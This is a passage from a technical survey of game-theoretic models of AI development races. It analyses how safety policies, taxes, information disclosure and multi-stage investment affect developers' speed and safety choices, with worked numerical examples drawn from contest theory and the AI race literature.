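With more than two developers, the ratio rule gives the same formula, with the rivals' total speed $Y$ in place of $y$. The cross-partial is positive only if $x>Y$, which means that the developer's chance of winning is above one half. Loury's patent race follows a similar rule. A developer with a 40 percent chance of winning is ahead of two rivals with 30 percent each, but it still speeds up when one of them slows down. At most one developer can have a chance above one half, and in a race between three or more similar developers, none does.

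If a second laggard with a prize of 1 joins the earlier example, the leader's speed is 0.69 and each laggard's is 0.10. If one laggard then drops out, the leader slows to 0.64 and the other laggard speeds up to 0.16. So when one of three companies commits to a small slowdown in such a contest, at most one of its rivals also slows down.

When developers are similar, each would rather commit to going faster. Dixit showed that with many players, any one of them will commit to more effort than it would choose if all moved at once, provided there is no odds-on favourite. Suppose three identical developers compete for a prize of 1. If they all choose at once, each chooses a speed of 0.22. If one can commit first, it chooses 0.375, and the others slow to 0.19 each. Total speed rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

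*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows more generally that total effort rises when later players can observe earlier players' effort. Two identical players under the ratio rule are an exception, because each is exactly at the one-half threshold. Making developers' speeds public could therefore accelerate a race between three similar companies.

The threshold of one half is specific to the ratio rule and its close relatives. For his wider family of rules, Kirkegaard finds that in any pair of developers with the same technology, the one less likely to win treats their speeds as substitutes, slowing down when the other speeds up. When there are more than two developers, the likelier winner of the pair may either speed up or slow down in response to the other.

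### Predictions when best responses rise and fall

If one of two developers always wins, their chances add up to 1, so their cross-partials sum to zero. The contest therefore can't be supermodular or submodular, because actions that are complements for one developer are substitutes for the other. Reversing the order of one developer's actions made a two-developer race with substitute speeds supermodular, but here it only swaps the two roles. Transforming the payoffs doesn't help either, because it leaves best responses unchanged, and the laggard's still both rises and falls.

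Gama and Rietzke deal with this by applying the order method to one region of speeds at a time. When $n$ identical developers all choose speed $x$, each one's rivals have a total speed of $(n-1)x$, which is at least $x$. Every symmetric equilibrium is therefore in the region where no developer has more than an even chance of winning. In that region, a developer's best response never rises with its rivals' total speed. If there were two symmetric equilibria, the one with the higher speed would also have the higher rivals' total, which would contradict this. So there can be only one symmetric equilibrium, except in a special case with two developers.

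A tax on speed lowers a developer's best response to every total, so it never raises the equilibrium speed. A larger prize never lowers the equilibrium speed, and each developer goes no faster when another one enters. Gama and Rietzke don't assume smooth payoffs or convex costs, so these results apply even if developers have to pay a large fixed cost to take part.

The effect on developers' payoffs is less predictable. In 1997, Kofi Nti showed that competitors benefit from a larger prize if the contest has decreasing returns to effort. Gama and Rietzke give an example with increasing returns in which raising the prize from 4 to 8 makes both competitors eight times as fast and reduces each one's payoff from 1 to 0.

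For unequal developers, *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests* (Jensen 2015) extends Jensen's results with Acemoglu on total speed to the ratio rule, under which payoffs jump when everyone stops. Under the same condition on the curvature of costs, there is only one equilibrium. If a small policy change lowers some developers' gains from speed, a developer with a better than even chance of winning slows down, while one with a less than even chance speeds up unless the change also affects it directly.

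When a tax applies to both developers, the laggard may slow down or speed up. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to both, but a unit of speed costs the leader 0.25 and the laggard 1. The equilibrium speeds are again 0.64 and 0.16. A tax of 0.1 per unit of speed slows the leader to 0.52, but the laggard speeds up slightly, to 0.17, because the tax raises the leader's costs by a larger percentage. Total speed falls from 0.80 to 0.69.

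### Narrowing or widening the gap

Governments may want to help a laggard for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preventing a monopoly. The next table shows the effects of several policies in the example with prizes of 4 and 1. In the fourth row, the leader's speed counts half as much in deciding who wins, perhaps because a government buyer favours the laggard's product.

| Policy | Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Total | Leader's chance |
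|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Double the leader's costs | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Halve the laggard's costs | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 67% |
| Count the leader's speed at half | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 67% |
| Double the laggard's costs | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 89% |
| Halve the leader's costs | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 89% |

Three of these policies reduce the leader's chance of winning to 67 percent, but only the one that raises the leader's costs also reduces total speed. The handicap speeds up both developers because it makes the race closer without raising the cost of speed. Earlier work described by Kirkegaard found that an organiser who wants more effort should usually handicap the favourite until the odds are even, so a regulator who wants less speed should be wary of such a handicap.

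Throughout Kirkegaard's family of two-player contests with a common technology, lowering the underdog's costs makes both developers faster, while lowering the favourite's costs makes the favourite faster and the underdog slower. The effect on total effort is not robust. *Simple equilibria in general contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gurtler, 2022) shows that greater differences between competitors can increase effort.

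Drugov and Ryvkin point out that the effect can even depend on how we measure inequality. If the prizes change from 4 and 1 to 2.5 each, total speed rises from 0.80 to 1.25. But if both prizes are 1 and the developers differ in their costs, as in the tax example, replacing costs of 0.25 and 1 with 0.625 each leaves total speed at 0.80. Both changes make the developers equal, but the first preserves the average prize and the second preserves the average cost.

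### When the lead is an outcome of the race

Kirkegaard defines the favourite for a particular pair of efforts, so the favourite can change. The developers' speeds determine who leads, but we can still use the lead to predict the response to a small cut, because we only need the odds at the speeds where the developers start. A large cut can change the order, as it did when the leader went from 0.64 to 0.04. The prizes and costs determine the starting odds. With equal costs, the leader's chance in the two-developer example is its prize divided by the sum of the prizes, so a policy that changed which prize was larger would also swap the developers' roles.

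The leader is the developer more likely to win, even if it is the slower one. Suppose developer 1 has a prize of 2 and a head start worth 0.3 units of speed, while developer 2 has a prize of 1. Developer 1 chooses a speed of 0.14 and developer 2 chooses 0.22, but developer 1 wins with probability two thirds. If developer 2 commits to slowing to 0.15, developer 1 slows to 0.10. An observer who assumed that the faster developer was the leader would have predicted that developer 1 would speed up.

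The objection is stronger when developers use different technologies. For example, one may take unusual approaches with highly variable results while another makes steady progress. Kirkegaard shows that speeds may then be substitutes even for the favourite. The usual pattern returns if, roughly, one developer's technology is both more productive and more responsive to effort, and that developer values the prize at least as much as its rival does. A company that is ahead because of past work but gains little from further effort may not meet these conditions.

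Developers can also invest before the contest to become the favourite, so a policy may change who leads before it changes anyone's speed. But in a two-developer race with a common technology, mistaking the leader for the laggard matters least when the race is close, because the cross-partial is zero at even odds and neither developer responds much to a small cut by the other.

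## When developers do not know each other's capability

How a developer responds to a rival can depend on which of them is ahead, but developers often don't know this. Economists model such a race as a Bayesian game, in which each developer knows its own capability (its "type") and has beliefs about its rivals' capabilities. A developer's strategy specifies its speed for each capability it might have. In equilibrium, each developer's strategy maximizes its expected payoff, given its beliefs and its rivals' strategies.

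When developers do not know each other's capability, "monotone" can mean either that a more capable developer goes faster than a less capable one would in the same equilibrium, or that a policy moves the whole equilibrium in one direction. The second claim doesn't follow from the first.

### Two claims about monotone equilibria

Suppose two developers can each go slow or fast, and each has a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With complements, a developer's gain from going fast is its own capability minus a fixed penalty of 0.75, plus 0.5 if the rival also goes fast. With substitutes, the penalty is 0.25 and a fast rival subtracts 0.5. In both cases, each developer goes fast if its capability is above a threshold.

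| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds without a tax | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer 1's threshold if it pays a tax of 0.15 for going fast | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Developer 2's threshold after the tax | 0.6 | 0.4 |

More capable developers go faster in every row. But the tax on developer 1 lowers developer 2's probability of going fast from 50 to 40 percent under strategic complements, and raises it from 50 to 60 percent under strategic substitutes.

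### When more capable developers go faster

A developer's plan is increasing if a higher capability never leads to a lower speed. Athey (2001) shows in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games* that if every developer has an increasing best response whenever its rivals all use increasing plans, then an equilibrium in increasing plans exists, and no developer has to choose at random. The theorem assumes that the number of speeds is finite and that no single capability has a positive probability. With a finite number of speeds, an increasing plan is a list of the capabilities at which the developer moves up to the next speed, which makes an equilibrium easier to look for. Athey also extends the result to some games in which payoffs jump, such as first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid.

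*Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) allows actions and types to have several parts. A developer might, for example, choose both computing power and staff. The result requires each developer's expected payoff to be quasisupermodular in its own actions and to satisfy single crossing in its actions and type.

Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, weakens the conditions for an equilibrium in increasing plans. If two plans are both best responses, so is a plan that follows one of them for some capabilities and the other for the rest. This lets Reny gradually turn one increasing best response into another, and so use a more powerful fixed-point theorem. When rivals use increasing plans, the developer must still have an increasing best response, and if it has two, the plan that takes the higher of their two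 actions at each capability must also be a best response. Single crossing helps to show that these requirements hold but isn't necessary. Reny also lets the modeller choose how to order types. One auction with risk-averse bidders has an equilibrium that is monotone in a different order, though none is monotone in the usual one.

None of these theorems requires strategic complements. Reny points out that in a first-price auction, a bidder may raise its bid when a rival raises its high bids slightly, but lower it when the rival raises them a lot. Each bidder still bids more when it thinks the item is worth more.

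### How averaging can destroy single crossing

A developer that doesn't know its rival's type has to average its payoff over the possible types. Suppose the rival is either type A or type B, and the table gives the developer's gain from speeding up.

| Own capability | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain against type A | −1 | −5 | 1 |
| Gain against type B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −2 | 3 |

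Against either type of rival, the gain from speeding up never turns from positive to negative as the developer's capability rises, so single crossing holds. But if the two types are equally likely, the expected gain is the average of the two gains, and the developer speeds up at low and high capability but not at medium. This happens whenever the probability of type A is between 3/8 and 2/3. Outside that range, the developer's plan is increasing in capability.

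Quah and Strulovici identified the condition that prevents this, which they call signed-ratio monotonicity. Where speeding up brings a gain against one type and a loss against the other, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not grow as capability rises. They prove that when two gains each satisfy single crossing, every weighted sum of them does too if and only if this condition holds. In the table, the ratio rises from 1/2 at low capability to 5/3 at medium, so the condition fails. If the loss against type A at medium capability were at most 1.5, the plan would be increasing for any probabilities.

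If the gain from a higher action rises with a developer's capability against every type of rival, the expected gain also rises with capability, as long as the probabilities of facing each type are fixed. Risk aversion can undo this property, called increasing differences, because payoffs that have it in money may not have it in utility. Quah and Strulovici consider a firm that doesn't know how strong demand will be. Lower marginal costs would raise its best output if it knew demand, but may not if it is uncertain and risk-averse. Lower costs still raise output if the firm becomes less averse to a given risk as it gets richer, and if stronger demand raises the price and makes the price less sensitive to output in percentage terms.

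Another solution is to assume that payoffs are log-supermodular, a condition Athey (1998) studied in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*. A positive payoff is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular. Averaging preserves this property, but the property must hold for every pair of variables, including the developer's capability and its rival's. The next table shows why.

| Own capability | Weak rival: slow, fast | Strong rival: slow, fast | Average: slow, fast |
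|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, 8 | 10, 15 | 10, 11.5 |
| High | 40, 32 | 10, 15 | 25, 23.5 |

Whether a developer's capability is low or high, going fast lowers its payoff by 20 percent against a weak rival and raises it by 50 percent against a strong one. Yet if both rivals are equally likely, the developer goes fast when its capability is low and slow when it is high. At high capability, its payoff against a weak rival is so much larger that the 20 percent loss outweighs the 50 percent gain against a strong one. Log-supermodularity rules this out by requiring higher capability to raise the payoff against a strong rival by at least as large a percentage as against a weak one.

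This also solves the earlier problem of taking logarithms of race payoffs when rivals' capabilities are unknown. If the payoff is log-supermodular, so is its average over those capabilities, and taking the logarithm of that average does not change the developer's choice.

### When a policy moves every plan in the same direction

Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, assume that actions are strategic complements, that each player's payoff has increasing differences in its own action and everyone's types, and that beliefs rise with type. In an AI race, where a developer's type is its capability and its action is its speed, the last assumption means that a more capable developer assigns at least as high a probability as a less capable one to its rivals exceeding any given level of capability. Under these assumptions, there is a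 highest and a lowest equilibrium, and in both of them a more capable developer goes at least as fast as a less capable one.

A tax on speed then never makes a developer faster in either of these equilibria, whatever its capability, just as in a race with known capabilities.

Van Zandt and Vives also show that these equilibria rise when players' beliefs about one another's types shift upwards. Suppose each developer in the first example comes to think that its rival's capability is the higher of two random draws instead of one. Under complements, the threshold for going fast falls from 0.5 to 0.29, so news that rivals are more capable speeds up developers whose own capability hasn't changed. Under substitutes, the same news raises the threshold to 0.58.

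The condition on beliefs is plausible if developers use the same published methods, since a developer that finds itself capable can infer that others probably are too. It fails if developers compete for a fixed pool of engineers. For example, suppose the two capabilities always add up to 1, and developer 2 goes fast when its capability is above 0.5. With complements, developer 1's best response is to go fast if its capability is between 0.25 and 0.5, slow between 0.5 and 0.75, and fast above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, it knows that its rival is weak and will go slow. With substitutes, the same pattern appears if the two capabilities are always equal.

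### An early model of an AI race with private capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the early formal models of a race to build AI. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, and its score is $c-s$. The team with the highest score builds the AI and avoids a disaster with probability $s$. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds the AI without a disaster, $1-e$ if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, $e$, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger $\mu$ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

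Suppose each team knows only its own capability. If it cuts its safety slightly, it loses that amount of safety in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability $(c/\mu)^{n-1}$. In return, it may overtake a rival with almost the same score. In a symmetric equilibrium, that rival also has almost the same safety level, so winning in its place is worth $s-(1-e)s=es$. Balancing the loss against the gain gives

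$$e(n-1)\,s(c)=c\,[1-s'(c)],\qquad\text{so}\qquad s(c)=\min\Big(1,\frac{c}{1+e(n-1)}\Big).$$

| Own capability | Safety, 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | Safety, 2 teams, $e=1$ | Safety, 5 teams, $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

More capable teams are safer, and more enmity or more rivals make each team less safe. We can check which of these conclusions depend on the even spread of capability. Let $F(c)$ be the probability that a rival's capability is below $c$. As long as no team reaches full safety, the same reasoning gives

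$$s(c)=\int_0^c\left(\frac{F(z)}{F(c)}\right)^{e(n-1)}dz.$$

The ratio in brackets is at most 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. More enmity or another rival therefore lowers safety at every capability, for any smooth distribution.

The score also rises with capability for any distribution. If a team holds its score fixed, an extra unit of capability lets it keep an extra unit of safety. The extra safety is worth more to a team with a higher score, because such a team is more likely to win. The payoff therefore has increasing differences in score and capability, whatever the rivals do.

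A team's safety level does not always rise with its capability. Suppose two teams have $e=1$, and each team's capability has a 20 percent chance of being drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and an 80 percent chance of being drawn uniformly from 1 to 1.1. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, but a team with a capability of 1.1 chooses only 0.16, because it probably has a close rival. A regulator who relied on the original formula would expect the most capable team to be the safest.

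When $e=1$, the race is a first-price auction in which capability is the value of the item, the score is the bid and safety is the profit. The race therefore lacks strategic complements. Suppose a team with a capability of 1 wins if its score is at least as high as its rival's, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or some higher number.

| Rival's higher score | Team's best score | Team's safety |
|---|---|---|
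| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the rival cuts its higher score from 0.5 to 0.3, the team becomes safer, but a cut from 0.7 to 0.5 makes the team less safe because competing becomes worthwhile again. Van Zandt and Vives's theorem doesn't apply here, and the result about enmity came from solving for the equilibrium directly.

A policy that lowers safety at every capability can still reduce the probability of disaster, because it may also change who wins. With $e=0.5$ and $\mu=2$, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 19 to 44 percent, but with $\mu=6$ it lowers the probability from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. A team of a given capability is less safe when there are five teams, but the best of five is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

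### Whether learning about rivals raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared this race with two others. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, or 1 if that is smaller. If every team's capability is public, the safety level depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the best two teams. The second team can match a leader whose safety is $s$ by cutting its safety to $s-\Delta$. It would get $s-\Delta$ by winning and $(1-e)s$ by letting the leader win, so it lets the leader win if $s\le\Delta/e$. The leader therefore chooses $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1.

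The next table gives the probability of disaster with two teams.

| $\mu$ | $e$ | No information | Private capability | Public capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information increases danger, and knowing nothing is safest in their model. But they noted that public capability can be safer than private capability when $\mu$ and $e$ are low, as in the first row. When $\mu$ is large, public capability is more dangerous, because a private-information race is then dangerous only if both teams have low capability, which has a probability proportional to $1/\mu^2$. A public race is dangerous if the teams are close in capability, which has a probability roughly proportional to $1/\mu$.

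In the 2013 model, a team with even a tiny lead in score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this assumption with the logit rule for a race between two states. Each unit of lead in score multiplies a state's odds of winning by $\exp(m)$, so $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. At $m=6$, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

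This change can affect whether private or public capability is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, public capability is more dangerous than private capability when $m$ is above 6 and safer when $m$ is below 6. It is always at least as safe for developers to know no one's capability as for each to know only its own.

The case of two equally capable states helps explain the reversal. Write $\eta$ for enmity, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do. If both states know that they are level, each has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety raises that chance at a rate of $m/4$. Each state therefore stops cutting when

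$$\frac12=\frac m4\,\eta s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{2}{\eta m},$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.11 at $m=20$ and 0.37 at $m=6$, while in the 2013 model it would be zero. Close races are the main danger when capability is public, and a noisier contest makes them much safer. When capability is private, a state doesn't know whether it is in a close race, so it responds less to the same change in $m$. A noisier contest also makes a corner-cutting laggard more likely to win, which works in the other direction.

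The threshold of 6 is specific to these parameter values. The 2013 formulas give almost the same danger for private and public capability at these values, as the middle row of the table shows, so the gap in danger nearly vanishes again when $m$ is very large. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the ranking depends on $m$, but determining whether publishing capabilities would make a real race safer would still require estimates of decisiveness, enmity and the spread of capability.

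One suggestion is to judge decisiveness by how confident participants are about the path to the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen and governments were spending heavily. This fits the model, but the war also made winning more valuable over the same period, so we can't attribute the change to decisiveness alone.

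Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's safety matters too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If the winner's and loser's safety matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capability choose 45 percent less safety, unless they would otherwise have chosen the maximum. The reversal at $m=6$ appears even when only the winner can cause a disaster, so it comes from making the contest less decisive.

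In both models, someone outside the race decides what the competitors know, and capability is fixed before they choose. Real developers can decide what to reveal. They can also hide a finished system for months before deploying it, so the order of moves matters.

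## When the race has several stages

AI developers order chips and build data centres years before they know how close the race will be. These decisions change the later contest, so a developer choosing how much to invest has to predict how its rivals will behave in it. A developer that would slow down during the contest if its rival did may still respond to that rival's early restraint by investing more.

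### Investing before a contest

Consider again the contest between a leader and a laggard, in which the ratio rule decides the winner and each unit of speed costs 1. Let the prizes be $a$ and $b$ and the speeds $x$ and $y$. In equilibrium, each developer's marginal gain from speed equals its cost:

$$\frac{ay}{(x+y)^2}=1,\qquad \frac{bx}{(x+y)^2}=1.$$

Solving these equations gives $x=a^2b/(a+b)^2$ and $y=ab^2/(a+b)^2$. The first developer wins with probability $p=a/(a+b)$, so its payoff from the contest is

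$$V=ap-x=\frac{a^3}{(a+b)^2}.$$

Now suppose that before the contest, each developer can spend money to raise its own prize, perhaps by signing up customers. To see how one developer's investment affects the other's gain from investing, we differentiate $V$ with respect to $b$ and then $a$:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b}=-\frac{2a^3}{(a+b)^3},\qquad \frac{\partial^2V}{\partial a\,\partial b}=-\frac{6a^2b}{(a+b)^4}.$$

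The first developer's cross-partial derivative is negative whichever prize is larger, and by symmetry, so is the second developer's. Early investments are therefore substitutes for both developers, although speed in the contest is a complement for the leader.

The value of another unit of prize explains this. It equals

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a}=3p^2-2p^3=p+p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The developer collects the extra unit with probability $p$, and the remaining term comes from its rival's response. A laggard invests less when the leader's prize grows, but a leader invests more when the laggard's prize grows. The total rises with $p$, which falls when the rival invests more.

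For example, suppose the leader can raise its prize from 4 to 5 and the laggard from 1 to 2. The table shows how much each gains in the contest, before paying for the investment.

| | Gain if rival doesn't invest | Gain if rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Laggard | 0.18 | 0.14 |

If investing costs the leader 0.85 and the laggard 0.16, each invests only if the other doesn't. If the laggard was going to invest but commits not to, the leader invests instead, so the leader's prize rises from 4 to 5 and the laggard's falls from 2 to 1. Both then go slower in the contest, the leader dropping from 0.89 to 0.69 and the laggard from 0.44 to 0.14. Someone who looked only at the leader's higher early spending would therefore misjudge the effect on speed.

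The sign also depends on what the investment improves. Suppose both prizes are 1, and early investment raises a developer's productivity, meaning the speed it gets for each unit of cost. If the productivities are $a$ and $b$, the first developer's payoff is $a^2/(a+b)^2$, and its cross-partial is

$$\frac{2a(a-2b)}{(a+b)^4}.$$

This is positive if $a>2b$, that is, if the developer's probability of winning is above two thirds. A strong leader then gains more from improving its technology when the laggard improves too, while the laggard still gains less from improving when the leader does. So whether a laggard's early restraint slows the leader's investment could depend on whether the money goes into finding customers or into better engineering.

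### How complementarity can disappear between stages

To analyse a two-stage game, economists first find the second-stage equilibrium $s^*(\omega)$ for every possible list $\omega$ of first-stage actions. They then treat the first stage as a game in which each player $i$ chooses its action to maximise $V_i(\omega)=u_i(s^*(\omega),\omega)$.

Vives (2006), in *Strategic Complementarities in Multi-Stage Games*, gives conditions under which this function has complementarities. For two stages, Vives and Vravosinos summarise them as follows:

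- Each player's payoff has increasing differences in every pair of variables, across both stages.
- Each player's payoff is increasing and convex in its rivals' second-stage actions.
- Rivals' second-stage equilibrium actions are supermodular in the first-stage actions.

The contest above fails the first condition because speeds are substitutes for the laggard. Races can also fail the second, because a faster rival usually makes a racer worse off.

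Suppose two developers each decide whether to build a large data centre, which adds 1 to the builder's payoff, and later decide whether to go fast. Going fast lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5 but adds 1 for each data centre that exists, whoever owns it, perhaps because customers switch to AI only when there is plenty of capacity. It adds another 0.2 if the rival also goes fast. A developer loses 3 if its rival goes fast, whether or not it goes fast itself. Every pair of decisions is complementary or independent, so the first condition holds.

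In the second stage, both developers go fast if both have built a data centre, and otherwise neither goes fast. The next table gives a developer's total payoff.

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |
| Build | 1 | −1.3 |

Each developer wants to build a data centre only if the other doesn't, because two data centres would start a race. So if one commits not to build, the other builds. Early investments are therefore substitutes, even though no actions are substitutes within either stage or between the stages. If a fast rival instead benefited a developer by 3, building would be worth 4.7 when the rival built, and early investments would be complements.

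We could try to satisfy the second condition by measuring every action as restraint, since a developer benefits from its rival's restraint. That preserves the complementarities, but the third condition then fails here because one developer's decision not to build is enough to prevent the race, so a second such decision adds nothing.

When a game has more than two stages, we also need a condition on how today's actions change tomorrow's circumstances. *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (2009), the published version of Vives's paper, requires tomorrow's circumstances to be increasing and supermodular in today's actions and circumstances. Supermodularity means, for example, that an extra research team adds at least as much to next year's capability when this year's capability is higher.

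### Plans for every contingency

Another approach treats a player's whole plan as one action and applies the usual conditions to it. Suppose two developers choose slow or fast in each of two stages. The first stage has four possible outcomes, so a plan must specify five choices, one for the first stage and one after each outcome, including the outcomes that the developer's own first move rules out.

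Echenique took this approach in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities* (2000; journal version 2004). He required each player's payoff to satisfy Milgrom and Shannon's two conditions, quasisupermodularity and single crossing, both in the whole game and after every history. The set of subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is a best response after every history, then has a highest and a lowest member. But he found that only "a very restrictive class of games" meets these conditions.

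Feng and Sabarwal (2019), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2× 2 Games*, show how restrictive the assumption of strategic complements is. Developer 1 needs a plan for the case where it starts slow and developer 2 starts fast. If developer 2 starts slow instead, that case never arises, so planning to go fast there is exactly as good as planning to go slow. By single crossing, planning to go fast must then be at least as good when developer 2 does start fast.

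The situation also never arises if developer 1 starts fast, so the two plans tie in that case too. Quasisupermodularity implies that if planning to go fast were strictly better after a slow start, it would also be strictly better after a fast start. It isn't, so it can't be strictly better after a slow start either. Developer 1 must therefore be exactly indifferent between slow and fast in this situation, whatever developer 2 does next. If we drew the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, such a tie would have probability zero.

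Two-stage games can have complementarity, but the definition fails to capture it because it compares plans for situations that the players avoid. Feng and Sabarwal find many more games with strategic complements when they require only that each player's best plans rise with its rival's plan. These games still have a highest and a lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Even this larger class of games is restrictive. Feng and Sabarwal prove that, when all outcomes have different payoffs, a developer's best choices in these games depend on its rival's first move but not on the rival's plans for the second stage. In the second stage, the developer does best to match the speed its rival chose in the first. The class excludes games in which a developer would go fast in the second stage only if it expected its rival to go fast at the same time.

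Longer games need further assumptions. Curtat (1996) studied games that continue indefinitely while chance and the players' actions change the state of the world, such as each developer's capability. As Vives and Vravosinos describe, Curtat found an equilibrium in which a higher state is worth more to every player. Among other things, he assumed that:

- actions are complements in every period;
- each player benefits when its rivals' actions or the state are higher;
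- higher actions and states make higher future states more likely;
- a player's own action affects its marginal payoff more than its rivals' actions do, in a precise sense that economists call diagonal dominance.

Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014) relaxed several of these assumptions but strengthened some about how the state changes. They found a highest and a lowest equilibrium, though players' actions in them need not rise with the state.

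Even if actions are complements in every period, a player may respond to a rival's move today by moving in the opposite direction later. In a model by Jun and Vives (2004), two firms compete on price, so their prices are complements. If changing output is costly, a firm that produces more today leads its rival to produce less tomorrow. If changing prices is costly, a higher price today leads to a higher rival price tomorrow. According to Vives and Vravosinos, Mensch (2020) showed that with three or more periods, a player's best plan may not rise with its privately known type, even if payoffs are supermodular and types are independent.

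### A race against a moving safety threshold

Because the general theorems require such strong assumptions, economists usually solve particular dynamic models. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each change speed at any time. Speeds range from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum. A firm's capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

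The risk depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. At or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, the hazard rate of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is weakly increasing and concave in the distance. The hazard rate may jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the risk remains until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$, where $\alpha>\beta>0$. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, but both firms gain if they advance by the same amount. Development has no direct cost. Firms discount future profits at a rate $r>\alpha-\beta$.

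Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the threshold, and compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed $g$. Tied firms that are somewhat above the threshold pause until it catches up, but those too far above it race. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader lets it catch up, races further before doing so, or races forever, whichever gives the leader the highest payoff.

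To compare these, let $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ be the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. When both firms start at the threshold, the values of racing and pacing, relative to initial profits, are

$$R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda^{\text{eff}}},\qquad P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

When both firms race, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ than when both pace, so they prefer pacing together only if the effective hazard exceeds this rate. A leader that paces alone gives up more growth, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. These two rates divide the possible hazards into three regions.

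| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | No | Yes |

The middle region is $(1-g)\beta$ wide, so it widens the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits. In the top region, a leader at the threshold can gain by pacing briefly even if its rival never slows down, because the safer interval is worth more than the lost lead.

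In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $r=3$ and $g=0.5$, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. For tied firms at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing about 0.34. But if a firm at the threshold has a lead of 0.1 and its rival will always race, slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately.

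If the leader slows down, its rival keeps going at full speed until it catches up, whether it is following the pacing strategy or the racing one. An observer therefore can't tell the two strategies apart from the rival's speed during this period. A pacing rival slows down only after the firms are level.

Firms can also make their behaviour depend on the whole history of the race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, firms at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each always prefers it to mutual racing. To sustain it, each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after any departure. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one. When the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, and firms are patient enough, both are better off taking turns developing than pacing, even though this carries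 some risk.

### Signs that describe sets of equilibria

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate each weakly enlarge the set of parameters for which pacing is an equilibrium, and weakly shrink the set for which racing is. Pacing is an equilibrium if the ratio $\lambda^{\text{eff}}/(1-g)$ is at least $\alpha-\beta$, and racing is one if the ratio is at most $\alpha$.

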